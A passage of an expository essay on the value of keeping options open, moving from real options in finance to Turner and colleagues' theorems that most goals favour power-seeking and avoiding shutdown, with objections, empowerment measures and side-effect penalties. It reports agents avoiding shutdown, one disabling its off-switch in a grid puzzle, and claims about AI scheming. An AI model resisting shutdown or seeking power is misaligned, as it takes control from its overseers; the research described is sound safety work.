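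An agent's options also interact. An investor who holds calls on two shares can exercise both, so the prices of the calls add up, but someone who can live in only one city can't add up the values of all the cities she could move to. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, studied an investor who can build a small gas plant or a larger nuclear one, but can run only one at a time. At some electricity prices, the investor should build immediately if only one of the plants is possible, whichever one it is, but should wait if both are possible, to see which will be better. If the price then falls far enough, the investor should build the gas plant, even though its profits have just gone down. *Valuation of American Options on Multiple Assets* describes a similar effect in finance. An option on the better of two assets can be worth holding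 even when both are far above the strike, because one may later pull ahead of the other. A new possibility can therefore delay the use of all the others, even if it would have been the worse choice on its own.

Only the holder can exercise a call option, but most business opportunities are open to rivals. Suppose a rival may build a widget factory during the year and leave no room for another, and that building now would keep the rival out. Waiting is then worth $386 times the probability that the rival does not build, so the firm should build now if the chance of losing the market is above about 22 per cent. Capacity that a firm has already paid for can also deter rivals, as a later case about bargaining explains.

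Finally, Black and Scholes assume that the holder of an option can't change the share's volatility. Agents often can change the volatility of what they hold, and someone else may bear the losses. Black and Scholes pointed out that the shareholders of a company with debts own something like a call option on its assets, with the debt as the strike. Suppose a company owns $100 and owes $80. If it plays safe, the shareholders keep $20. If it takes a gamble that leaves it with $150 or $40, with equal probability, the shareholders get $70 or nothing, an average of $35. The lenders get $80 or $40, an average of $60. The gamble loses the company $5 on average, but the shareholders gain $15 on average.

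Volatility can also rise because many people use the same strategy. In the 1980s, large investors protected their portfolios by trading to copy the payoff of an option, which meant selling shares as prices fell. Duffie notes that some people blamed this practice for contributing significantly to the 1987 stock market crash.

### Taleb's general case for options

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argues that having options is a good policy in life generally. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) says that neither luck nor planning explains progress in technology and science. He credits convexity. A payoff is convex if it gains more from a favourable change than it loses from an equally large unfavourable one, as a call option's does. According to *summary from Book V, Chapter 19* (2021), a reader's notes on his book *Antifragile*, someone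 with a convex enough payoff can guess worse than at random and still do well, and does better as uncertainty grows.

If each attempt costs $1 and one in ten pays $20, someone who fails nine times out of ten still gains $1 per attempt on average. If each attempt costs $3, the same person loses $1 per attempt on average. The payoff has the same convex shape in both cases, so convexity alone does not make an option profitable on average, because the option also has to cost less than it is worth.

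Buying options in financial markets often doesn't pay off. The finance blog Falkenblog objects that options have long had poor average returns, especially those that pay only after a large price move. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found in 2001 that combinations of stock-index options designed to gain from large moves in either direction lost about 3 per cent a week on average. Sellers know that volatility is valuable and charge for it. Taleb replies in *Antifragile* that financial options are expensive because someone is selling them, while the most interesting options in life are free or cheap.

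This is true of some options, such as trying a new recipe or sending an unsolicited letter. It is less convincing where rivals can see the same cheap opportunity, or where the agent has to give up income to keep it. Attempts also compete for the same time and money. According to *Farnam Street's seven rules of anti fragility*, one of Taleb's rules is to spread resources equally over many attempts when payoffs are convex. The investor choosing between gas and nuclear power can't do this, and neither can someone choosing a career.

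Taleb accepts that trial and error doesn't always work, because some errors crash planes or collapse buildings. His case for trial and error is strongest when an agent's losses are small and certain to stay small. The widget firm is in that position only until it builds the factory, and it earns nothing before then.

### Do firms behave this way?

The best evidence for the theory comes from industries that sell a traded commodity. In a 2014 paper on oil drilling in Texas, Ryan Kellogg used the prices of options on oil futures to measure how volatile companies could expect oil prices to be. When expected volatility rose, companies drilled less, by close to the amount the theory implies is best. Oil is a favourable case for the theory, since an oil company can look up both the price of its product and the market's estimate of how uncertain that price is.

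Closing a mine is also costly to reverse, so the theory predicts that owners will keep a mine open through some losses and keep a closed one shut through some years when it could make a profit. Alberto Moel and Peter Tufano found this pattern in a 2002 study of 285 North American gold mines. They also found that whether a firm closed a mine depended on how its other mines were doing, which the simple model leaves out.

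In an experiment published in 2023, Saten Kumar, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Olivier Coibion gave randomly chosen managers of New Zealand firms different information about forecasts of economic growth, which changed how uncertain the managers were. Six months later, the firms whose managers had become more uncertain had invested less than they had planned. They had also cut prices and employment, and their sales had fallen. A wish to keep options open could explain the lower investment, but not obviously the price cuts. Managers who simply dislike risk might do many of the same things.

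Few managers seem to do the calculations. When John Graham and Campbell Harvey surveyed American and Canadian finance chiefs for a 2001 paper, about a quarter said they always or almost always considered real options when evaluating a project, compared with about three-quarters for net present value. Drillers may get close enough to the right answer with rules of thumb, since drilling somewhat too early or too late usually costs little.

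Firms also learn from each other. Paul Décaire, Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard found in 2020 that a company was much more likely to drill a shale well when other companies nearby had been drilling. Nearby drilling affected the decision about as much as volatility did. A neighbour's well provides information about the rock that the company would otherwise have to pay for. This gives each company a reason to let someone else drill first, but if they all wait, none of them learns anything.

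## A branching graph: proofs that most goals favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues measured the value of options that have no market price. They averaged how well an agent could do across a goal distribution, which assigns a probability to each goal the agent might have. They called this average POWER and proved that, under certain conditions, most goals favour the move that leaves more options.

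### Eight states and three moves

Their main example is a graph with eight states. The agent starts at a junction, where it has three moves:

- It can go to a dead end and stay there forever.
- It can go left into an entrance hall, and from there to L1 or L2. At L1 it can stay or cross to L2. It can't stay at L2, and has to go straight back to L1.
- It can go right into another entrance hall, and from there to R1 or R2. It can stay at either of them or cross to the other.

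No path leads back to the junction, so the first move is irreversible. The two sides are alike except that the agent can settle at R1 or R2 on the right, but only at L1 on the left.

The graph is a simple Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions in sequence. It specifies the states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. In this graph, the result of every action is certain.

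The agent's goal is defined by giving each state a number, its reward, which the agent collects for every step it spends there. Later rewards are scaled down by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step from now counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps from now counts γ² times as much, and so on. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond its next step, and agents become more patient as γ approaches 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total of discounted reward.

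### POWER in three places

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, R(s) is the reward at s, and E averages over the goal distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

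Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent at the dead end collects the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2 across draws, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

At R1 the agent settles at whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, by the n/(n+1) formula for informed choice, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3.

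L1 falls in between. If L1 has the higher reward, the agent stays. If L2 does, the agent crosses over, but it has to spend every second step back at L1. Either way it collects the higher reward on the first step, L1's own reward on the second, the higher one on the third, and so on. The higher reward averages 2/3 and L1's own averages 1/2. Each visit in the second group comes one step later and counts γ times as much, so

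POWER(L1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| State | What the agent can do | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | Stay, or alternate with L2 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 | Stay, or settle at R2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Turner and colleagues also show that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, that limit is 0.01. So a patient agent can gain or lose much POWER in one step only if it can't immediately step back.

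The definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so it implies that anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since anyone can pick the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows about. Under this version, an agent can gain power by learning, even if its environment stays the same. Their example has five final states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it has found the way to the three easy states it gets 3/4, and if it learns the whole graph it gets 5/6.

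### Which goals count

POWER depends on the goal distribution. Suppose the observer is certain that the agent wants only the dead end, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and L1 and R1 have none. The dead end can have more POWER than R1 even if the observer is less certain. If its reward is evenly spread between 0.8 and 1, and the other rewards between 0 and 1 as before, the dead end has a POWER of 0.9 and R1 still has 2/3. The heir who is sure to be crowned and can do nothing else had zero power by the logarithmic measure, but he has the maximum POWER if the goal distribution is centred on the crown.

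The claim that options bring POWER is false for some distributions, so Turner and colleagues needed a way to say that it holds for most. Their argument works by swapping rewards.

If a goal makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of the two entrance halls, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2 gives a new goal that makes right strictly better than left. This is because the agent can now copy on the right, step by step and for the same rewards, anything it could do on the left under the old goal, while on the left it can do only some of what it could do on the right before. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so each goal that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and at least as many goals favour right as favour left.

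More goals favour going right than going left, because some favour going right both before and after the exchange. One such goal gives a reward of 0.9 at L2, 0.8 at R2 and zero elsewhere. An agent on the left can collect the 0.9 only every second step, so going right is better unless γ is below 1/8. After the exchange, the larger reward is at R2, so going right is even better.

"Most goals" here means that, for any assignment of rewards to the eight states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards make right better than left as the reverse. There are 40,320 rearrangements if the rewards are all different. The same holds for distributions over rewards. The distribution centred on the dead end belongs to a family of eight, each centred on a different state. One of the eight gives the dead end more POWER than R1, two (those centred on R1 and R2) give R1 more, and the other five give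 the two states equal POWER.

The argument works only if the right side contains a copy of the left, meaning that some relabelling of states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. The agent must also be unable to reach either side except by choosing it at the junction. Turner and colleagues call these requirements hard to satisfy. The match can fail if chance moves the agent differently on the two sides.

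Counting permutations shows only that right is best for at least as many goals as left is, and the margin may be small. With evenly spread rewards and a very patient agent, right is the best of the three moves for about 47 per cent of goals, left for 29 per cent and the dead end for 24 per cent.

A move to a state with more POWER is also not always the best move for more goals. In another of their graphs, going north leads to a state from which the agent can reach any of three final states, while going north-east leads to one from which it can reach only two of them. The northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one 2/3. But north is the best move for only a third of goals, because the agent reaches the two shared final states sooner by going north-east.

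### Shutdown and patience

The dead end can stand for being switched off, which is why the result attracted attention in AI safety. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. If such an agent has several places where it could settle, then for any particular one of them, most goals lead it to settle somewhere else. This is true of both R2 and the dead end. A robot will probably not settle in the exact centre of a room, though it may well pass through. The dead end is different because an agent can't pass through it, so an agent that doesn't want to end up there must never enter.

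"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example, ignoring the usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns, and for most goals the best pattern is one of these.

An agent with γ = 0 compares only the next states, so the dead end and the two entrance halls each have a one in three chance of having the highest reward. As γ rises and the agent becomes more patient, what lies beyond the entrance halls counts for more, and the chance that the dead end is the best choice drops to 24 per cent. The left-right comparison holds at every discount rate, because the copy matches step by step. The shutdown result is proved only for γ = 1. Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so a move that gains POWER at 1 also gains it just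 below. They leave open whether the same is true of which moves are optimal.

They also conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, but their graph contains only one agent. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. In the terms used earlier, the theorems cover only "power to", and the claim about "power over" remains a conjecture.

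Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. For most goals, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will avoid breaking the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), turned this into a training method. The agent earns reward for its task and loses some for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Even when Turner chose those other goals at random, the agents avoided irreversible side effects.

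### Agents that do not choose the best

Hardly any real agent follows an optimal policy, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument holds without one. The paper simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes, which are the ghost, a cherry and an apple. An agent values one outcome at 10, one at 5 and one at 0, which gives six possible assignments. For each decision rule, one can count the assignments under which the agent is likelier to end up with fruit than with the ghost.

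| How the agent chooses | Fruit likelier | Equally likely | Ghost likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes better outcomes with higher probability | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes any outcome worth at least 3, at random | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Ignores the values and picks at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All but the last of these agents are what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetable. If such an agent's settings lead it to the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with a fruit's leads it to the fruit instead. The random agent qualifies trivially, since none of its settings make the ghost more likely. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For example, if going right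 leads to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, at least 500 times as many settings favour going right as favour going left.

The theorem assumes little. Even the agent that picks at random, which isn't seeking anything, survives two times in three. The theorem establishes that fruit is the likelier result because there are two fruits and one ghost.

The result can also depend on whether an agent's settings attach values to actions or to the situations the agent ends up in. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five actions. Suppose that climbing down a ladder is the only one that doesn't lead to death. If the settings attach values to actions, most of them favour one of the other four, and the agent dies. If they attach values to situations, most favour living, because the agent can reach many more situations alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability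 over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice.

Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that impressive training methods are often impressive because people can direct them at many different outcomes, and that such methods will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards can't make it go after treasure elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, can learn to collect whichever items earn the most.

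### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), reaches a related result without a graph. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, assumes that we know nothing about her desires, and treats how much she would like each possible outcome as random. The expected value is the same for every outcome, values above it are as likely as values equally far below it, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the others.

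In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, however complicated they are. With three or more actions, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of an action that might lead to any of many outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it is rarely very high or very low. An action with only one possible outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, her chances of choosing each of three actions are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

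Gallow finds that when Sia chooses in stages, she is biased toward actions that leave her more choices later. The simplest case has three outcomes, A, B and C. Going left leads to A. Going right leads to a second junction, where she can choose B or C. Each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, so it lies to the right with probability 2/3. If a coin decided between B and C, going right would be worth the average of the two, and she would be as likely to go left as right. As with the dam, the extra outcome matters only because she can choose it after finding out that it is better.

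The bias also shrinks if getting the extra choice has a drawback. If the values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and going right subtracts 0.1 from the value Sia gets, Sia goes right 57 per cent of the time. If it subtracts about 0.17, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Gallow's own example of a drawback is delay. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources makes the person wait longer.

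Philosophers also disagree about how a rational agent should choose in stages. In Gallow's example, Sia may give up paperclips to know less. A perfect predictor has already given her 100 paperclips if he foresaw that she would hand over one tomorrow. Today she can give up 90 to avoid hearing what he predicted. Suppose she prefers whichever action she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. If she stays ignorant, she will hand over the one paperclip, because doing so is a sign that she already has the 100, and she will end up with 9. If she hears the prediction, handing over a paperclip will seem pointless, so she will refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. On the standard view, she should give up the 90. On a rival view, she should keep them, plan today to hand over the one paperclip, and stick to that plan tomorrow, which leaves her with 99. The usual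 argument that free information can't hurt therefore assumes that the agent will later be willing to ignore it.

Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires unchanged, but none toward survival or the other three items on Bostrom's list. He thinks a bias toward having more choices later is not a bias toward power in any ordinary sense. If Sia is a highly disruptive agent, protecting her own life may leave more to chance than ending it. Having more options also takes more time to consider them and can make other agents resentful.

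### How far the theorems reach

Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue applies to all these results. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that a state may want power without wanting to wipe out its rivals, if only because it cares a little about the people who live in them. A common reply is that a superintelligence could get power with so few drawbacks that even a weak desire for it would be enough to make it seek power. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so assuming there are few drawbacks means assuming something about the agent's desires.

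Thorstad adds three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that they concern the wrong step of the argument. Avoiding shutdown would help an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show that the system would try, since an agent that wants to save whales also has a reason to stay switched on.

Another objection replaces the dead end in the graph with Dreamland, a large set of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, and the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. With 97 states in Dreamland and evenly spread rewards, a very patient agent enters it for about 97 per cent of goals. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers could make a dangerous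 system safe by giving it a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because no sensible agent would care which Dreamland state it was in, then all of Dreamland should count as one state, and the agent enters it for 24 per cent of goals, as it did with the dead end.

The theorem's defenders can reasonably answer that states outside a shutdown differ in ways that goals often concern, while states of counting sheep don't. But this assumes something about which differences agents care about, and counting permutations was appealing because it seemed to need no such assumption. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that counting every permutation equally is a choice and that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

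Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about any particular agent from permutations. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and swapping the values he gives those two acts would reverse his preference. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most permutations of his values would make him prefer a crime. But he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Similarly, a system that prefers shutdown to harming people may do so because of how its developers trained it, not by luck.

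Whether this objection succeeds depends on how training produces goals, which the 2021 theorems leave out. Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that designers do try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed the question more directly by assuming that a trained agent ends up with one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Many goals fit equally well and differ only in situations the agent has never met. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it faces a new choice about whether to allow it. The proof still relies on counting goals, but only those that training has not ruled out.

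Turner's view has changed. In his dissertation he predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system a reason to take over the world, and he put the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. In a footnote to his paper with Tadepalli, he noted that the proofs treat reward as the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward adjusts the network. The resulting system may not try to maximize reward, especially in unfamiliar situations. Turner and Tadepalli still speculated that different rewards would instil different goals, which would leave trained systems retargetable.

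In a 2024 essay, *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*, Turner rejected attempts to forecast a trained system's goals by counting the goals it could have. He was mainly criticising the claim that AI systems will secretly scheme against their developers, but that claim relies on the same kind of count. If he is right, even if a large majority of possible goals favour staying switched on, we can infer little about trained systems unless we also know which goals training tends to produce.

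## A robot on a grid: measuring how many futures an agent can reach

POWER averages over the goals an agent might have, so any result about it depends on which goals are included. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a measure that leaves goals out. They called it empowerment, meaning how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses.

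They took the mathematics from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy telephone line can carry only so much information, and Shannon called the maximum the capacity of the channel. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as the channel. An agent sends a message by acting and receives it by sensing the result some steps later. Its empowerment is

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

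A is the sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains when you know A. The difference between them is how much knowing the actions reduces the uncertainty. Empowerment is the largest difference that any probability distribution over action sequences can produce, so it depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

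### Counting cells

If chance plays no part, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when every outcome is equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, their introduction to the subject, that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart.

Suppose a robot stands on a large open grid. At each step it can move one cell north, east, south or west, or stay where it is, and after five steps it senses its position. It has 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell. From the middle it can reach every cell up to five steps away, or 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 61 cells, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. From a corner it can reach 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 cells, or 4.39 bits, and from halfway along a wall it can reach 36 cells, or 5.17 bits. In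 the 10-by-10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used in 2005, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which is 11 to 46 cells. The cells with the most empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze.

The robot's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. If the grid contains a box that the robot can both push and see, its empowerment is highest near the box, because it can end up in the same position with the box in several different places. If the robot can push the box but can't see it, its empowerment is the same as with no box. If it can't push the box, its empowerment is lower nearby because the box is in the way, whether or not the robot can see it.

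The score also depends on the number of steps, which the definition doesn't fix. With one step, a robot that can move only one cell in any direction before reaching a wall scores the same as a robot in an open field. With 18 steps or more on an open 10-by-10 grid, the robot can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores the same, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits. Every cell also scores the same if the robot can remember every action it took, because all 3,125 sequences then count as different outcomes. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that knows and can do everything finds no place better than any other.

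They offer empowerment as a formal version of being prepared. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no wine to open. They also hypothesize that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximizing empowerment, but say the evidence so far is inconclusive. The drawback for engineers is that a robot that maximizes empowerment won't go where someone wants it to go if that place has low empowerment.

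### What noise does to the figure

Now suppose a gust of wind sometimes picks up the robot at the end of its five steps and drops it at random on one of the cells it could have reached. If the gust comes with probability ε and the robot has N cells within reach, its chance of ending where it meant to is q = 1 − ε + ε/N, and each of the other cells has a probability of ε/N. The noise is the same whichever cell the robot aims for, so its empowerment is

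E = log₂ N + q log₂ q + (N − 1)(ε/N) log₂(ε/N).

| Chance of a gust | Empowerment in the middle | Equivalent number of certain cells | Empowerment in the corner | Equivalent number of certain cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.93 bits | 61 | 4.39 bits | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.89 bits | 30 | 3.53 bits | 12 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.03 bits | 4 | 1.34 bits | 2.5 |
| Certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a gust blows one time in ten, the equivalent number of cells in the middle of the grid halves, although the robot still reaches its intended cell nine times in ten. If the gust is certain, the robot may end up in any of 61 cells but cannot influence which one. Its empowerment is then zero. That seems right for a measure of power, since a person in a runaway car also has many possible futures but little control over which one happens.

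Noise can also destroy the conditions an agent needs to act at all. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a simulated agent on a small ring must keep repairing itself. As noise rises and repair takes more resources, the set of states in which the agent can keep going shrinks, and its empowerment falls along the same boundary. A skill that reduces slipping raises its empowerment.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

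An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* collects cases in which Turner and colleagues think empowerment gives the wrong answer. One is a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. For example, a robot might have to return to a hub after each visit to one of two rooms. Starting from the hub, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it can only be at the hub, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon lengthens. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER instead approaches 7/12 as the robot becomes more patient.

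Suppose a robot passes through one of two halls and then settles for good in one of two rooms. In one building each hall leads to its own room, and in a second building each hall leads to both rooms. In both buildings the robot can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But in the second building it can always combine the better hall with the better room. With evenly spread rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, its POWER is 0.67 there and 0.62 in the first building. Turner and colleagues note that empowerment could be repaired by counting whole paths instead of end points, which would give 2 bits for the second building and 1 for the first.

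On the grid, a patient robot in the corner has almost as much POWER as one in the middle, because it can walk out. The middle of an 11-by-11 grid is ten steps from the corner, and POWER can change only by a limited amount in each reversible step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.999, the two places therefore differ by at most 0.01. POWER is closer to ordinary usage here, since we don't usually call a person weak for standing in a corner.

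Empowerment leaves goals out, but the objection about Dreamland, the harmless region where an agent counts sheep forever, still applies to it. If the agent can tell Dreamland's 97 states apart and move freely among them, its empowerment there is 6.6 bits, more than in the middle of the grid, so someone still has to decide which differences between futures count.

### A force toward open paths

In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed what they called causal entropic forces. The idea is that a system moves toward states from which more different paths lie ahead. Their formula is

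F = T ∇S(x, τ).

S(x, τ) is the entropy, or spread, of the paths the system could follow from position x over the next time interval τ. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which this spread grows fastest, and T sets the strength of the force.

Wissner-Gross and Freer then simulated a few simple objects under this force. A particle in a box drifted to the centre. A pole hanging from a moving cart swung upright and stayed there, since an upright pole can fall into any other position with little effort. A disk used a smaller disk to free a third from a tube that the first could not enter. Two disks pulled on a string together to bring another within reach. Nobody had given any of these objects a goal. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested a deep connection between intelligence and maximizing entropy.

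Other physicists doubted the derivation. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that in discrete time the force is zero whenever the noise is the same everywhere. For example, a particle that moves one unit left or right at random at every tick has 2ⁿ possible paths over n ticks wherever it starts, so nothing pushes it towards one place over another. A force appears only if the noise depends on position, as it presumably does near the wall of a box. In continuous time, Kappen found the description incomplete because the entropy depends on a reference that the original paper did not specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximizes the diversity of accessible paths "only partially true".

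The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the simpler objection in the New Yorker that an ape choosing between a grape and a cucumber takes the grape, and does not hesitate forever to keep both options open.

Path entropy also differs from empowerment because it counts futures that a system might reach by chance, so a gust of wind raises path entropy but lowers empowerment. The simulations are evidence that many skilled-looking movements lead to places from which many futures are reachable. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the programmers supplied the force that produced the movements. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the idea more modestly, as a statement about what an observer knows. An observer who treats all of an animal's future paths as equally likely can still predict its next move. If one path leads left and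 three lead right, the observer predicts that the animal will go right with probability 3/4.

### Penalties for closing off futures

A robot that maximizes its own empowerment may take up space that people need. Several researchers have therefore tried instead to let an agent do its task but penalize it for the futures it closes off.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues propose one such penalty, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They compare the agent's current state with the state it would be in had it done nothing at the last step. For every state, they measure how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the comparison state, counting zero if it is no harder. The penalty is the average of these reductions in reachability.

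Suppose a robot moves around a 100-cell grid that contains one vase. The world has 200 states, because the robot can be in any of 100 cells with the vase whole or broken. Breaking the vase makes 100 of those states unreachable. If distance is ignored, the penalty is 100/200, or 0.5. With two vases the world has 400 states. Breaking the first adds a penalty of 0.5 and breaking the second adds another 0.25, so a robot that has broken one vase still has a reason not to break the other.

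Krakovna and colleagues tried this in small grid puzzles. In one, the shortest way to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the robot can never get it out. The agent with the penalty took a longer way that left the box movable. In another, a vase will break if it stays on a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the penalty is based on a comparison with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has an incentive to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because in that world the vase breaks. Comparing with the result of one idle step removes the incentive.

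Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing can leave harm unpenalized. If the driver of a moving car does nothing, the car will crash, so a crash would carry no penalty. The method also requires computing how reachable each state is from every other, which is impossible in a large world. And it gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, which would make the measure depend on goals again.

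Attainable utility preservation, the training method in Turner's dissertation, uses goals from the start. Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. The designer can divide this by the total value of the auxiliary goals under ∅, and then subtracts it, times a chosen weight, from the reward for the real task. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10 each if the agent does nothing, and an action would change them to 4, 10 and 15. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 5 = 11, or 0.37 after dividing by 30.

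The penalty treats the gain of 5 the same as a loss of 5. In one of the 2019 puzzles, the agent is about to be switched off and can disable the switch. Staying on lets it do better on every auxiliary goal, so an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while one penalized for gains as well did not.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved from those tiny worlds to a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and a careless agent can wreck patterns unrelated to its task. They had the agent preserve its ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal. It still completed its task and avoided many of the side effects, with a modest loss of efficiency. One random goal is probably enough because it depends on so many parts of the world that almost any large disruption changes how well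 the agent can pursue it.

In his dissertation, Turner recast the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its real task only after a delay. The agent's position is close to the dam planner's, since it should avoid actions now that might prove to be mistakes once it learns the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a calibrated successor to the method. The original method requires the designer to supply the auxiliary goals, name an action that counts as doing nothing, and know the best achievable value of every goal.

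Recent work on language model agents, which act by sending emails, editing files or calling other programs, mostly labels actions instead of measuring reachable futures. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent and proposes that every tool declare a reversibility class, so that a fixed procedure can treat a harmless search differently from sending an email, which can't be undone. It contrasts this with POLAR, a system that searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a call and rejects the call if its reversibility is too low. A declared label is predictable and takes little computation, but it covers only the consequences its author thought of.

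Training may be harder than labelling. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on side effects in language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation. In its experiments, none of the small agents trained on examples of mistakes learned to ask which person the user meant when a name in the contact list was ambiguous.

### Measuring language-model agents

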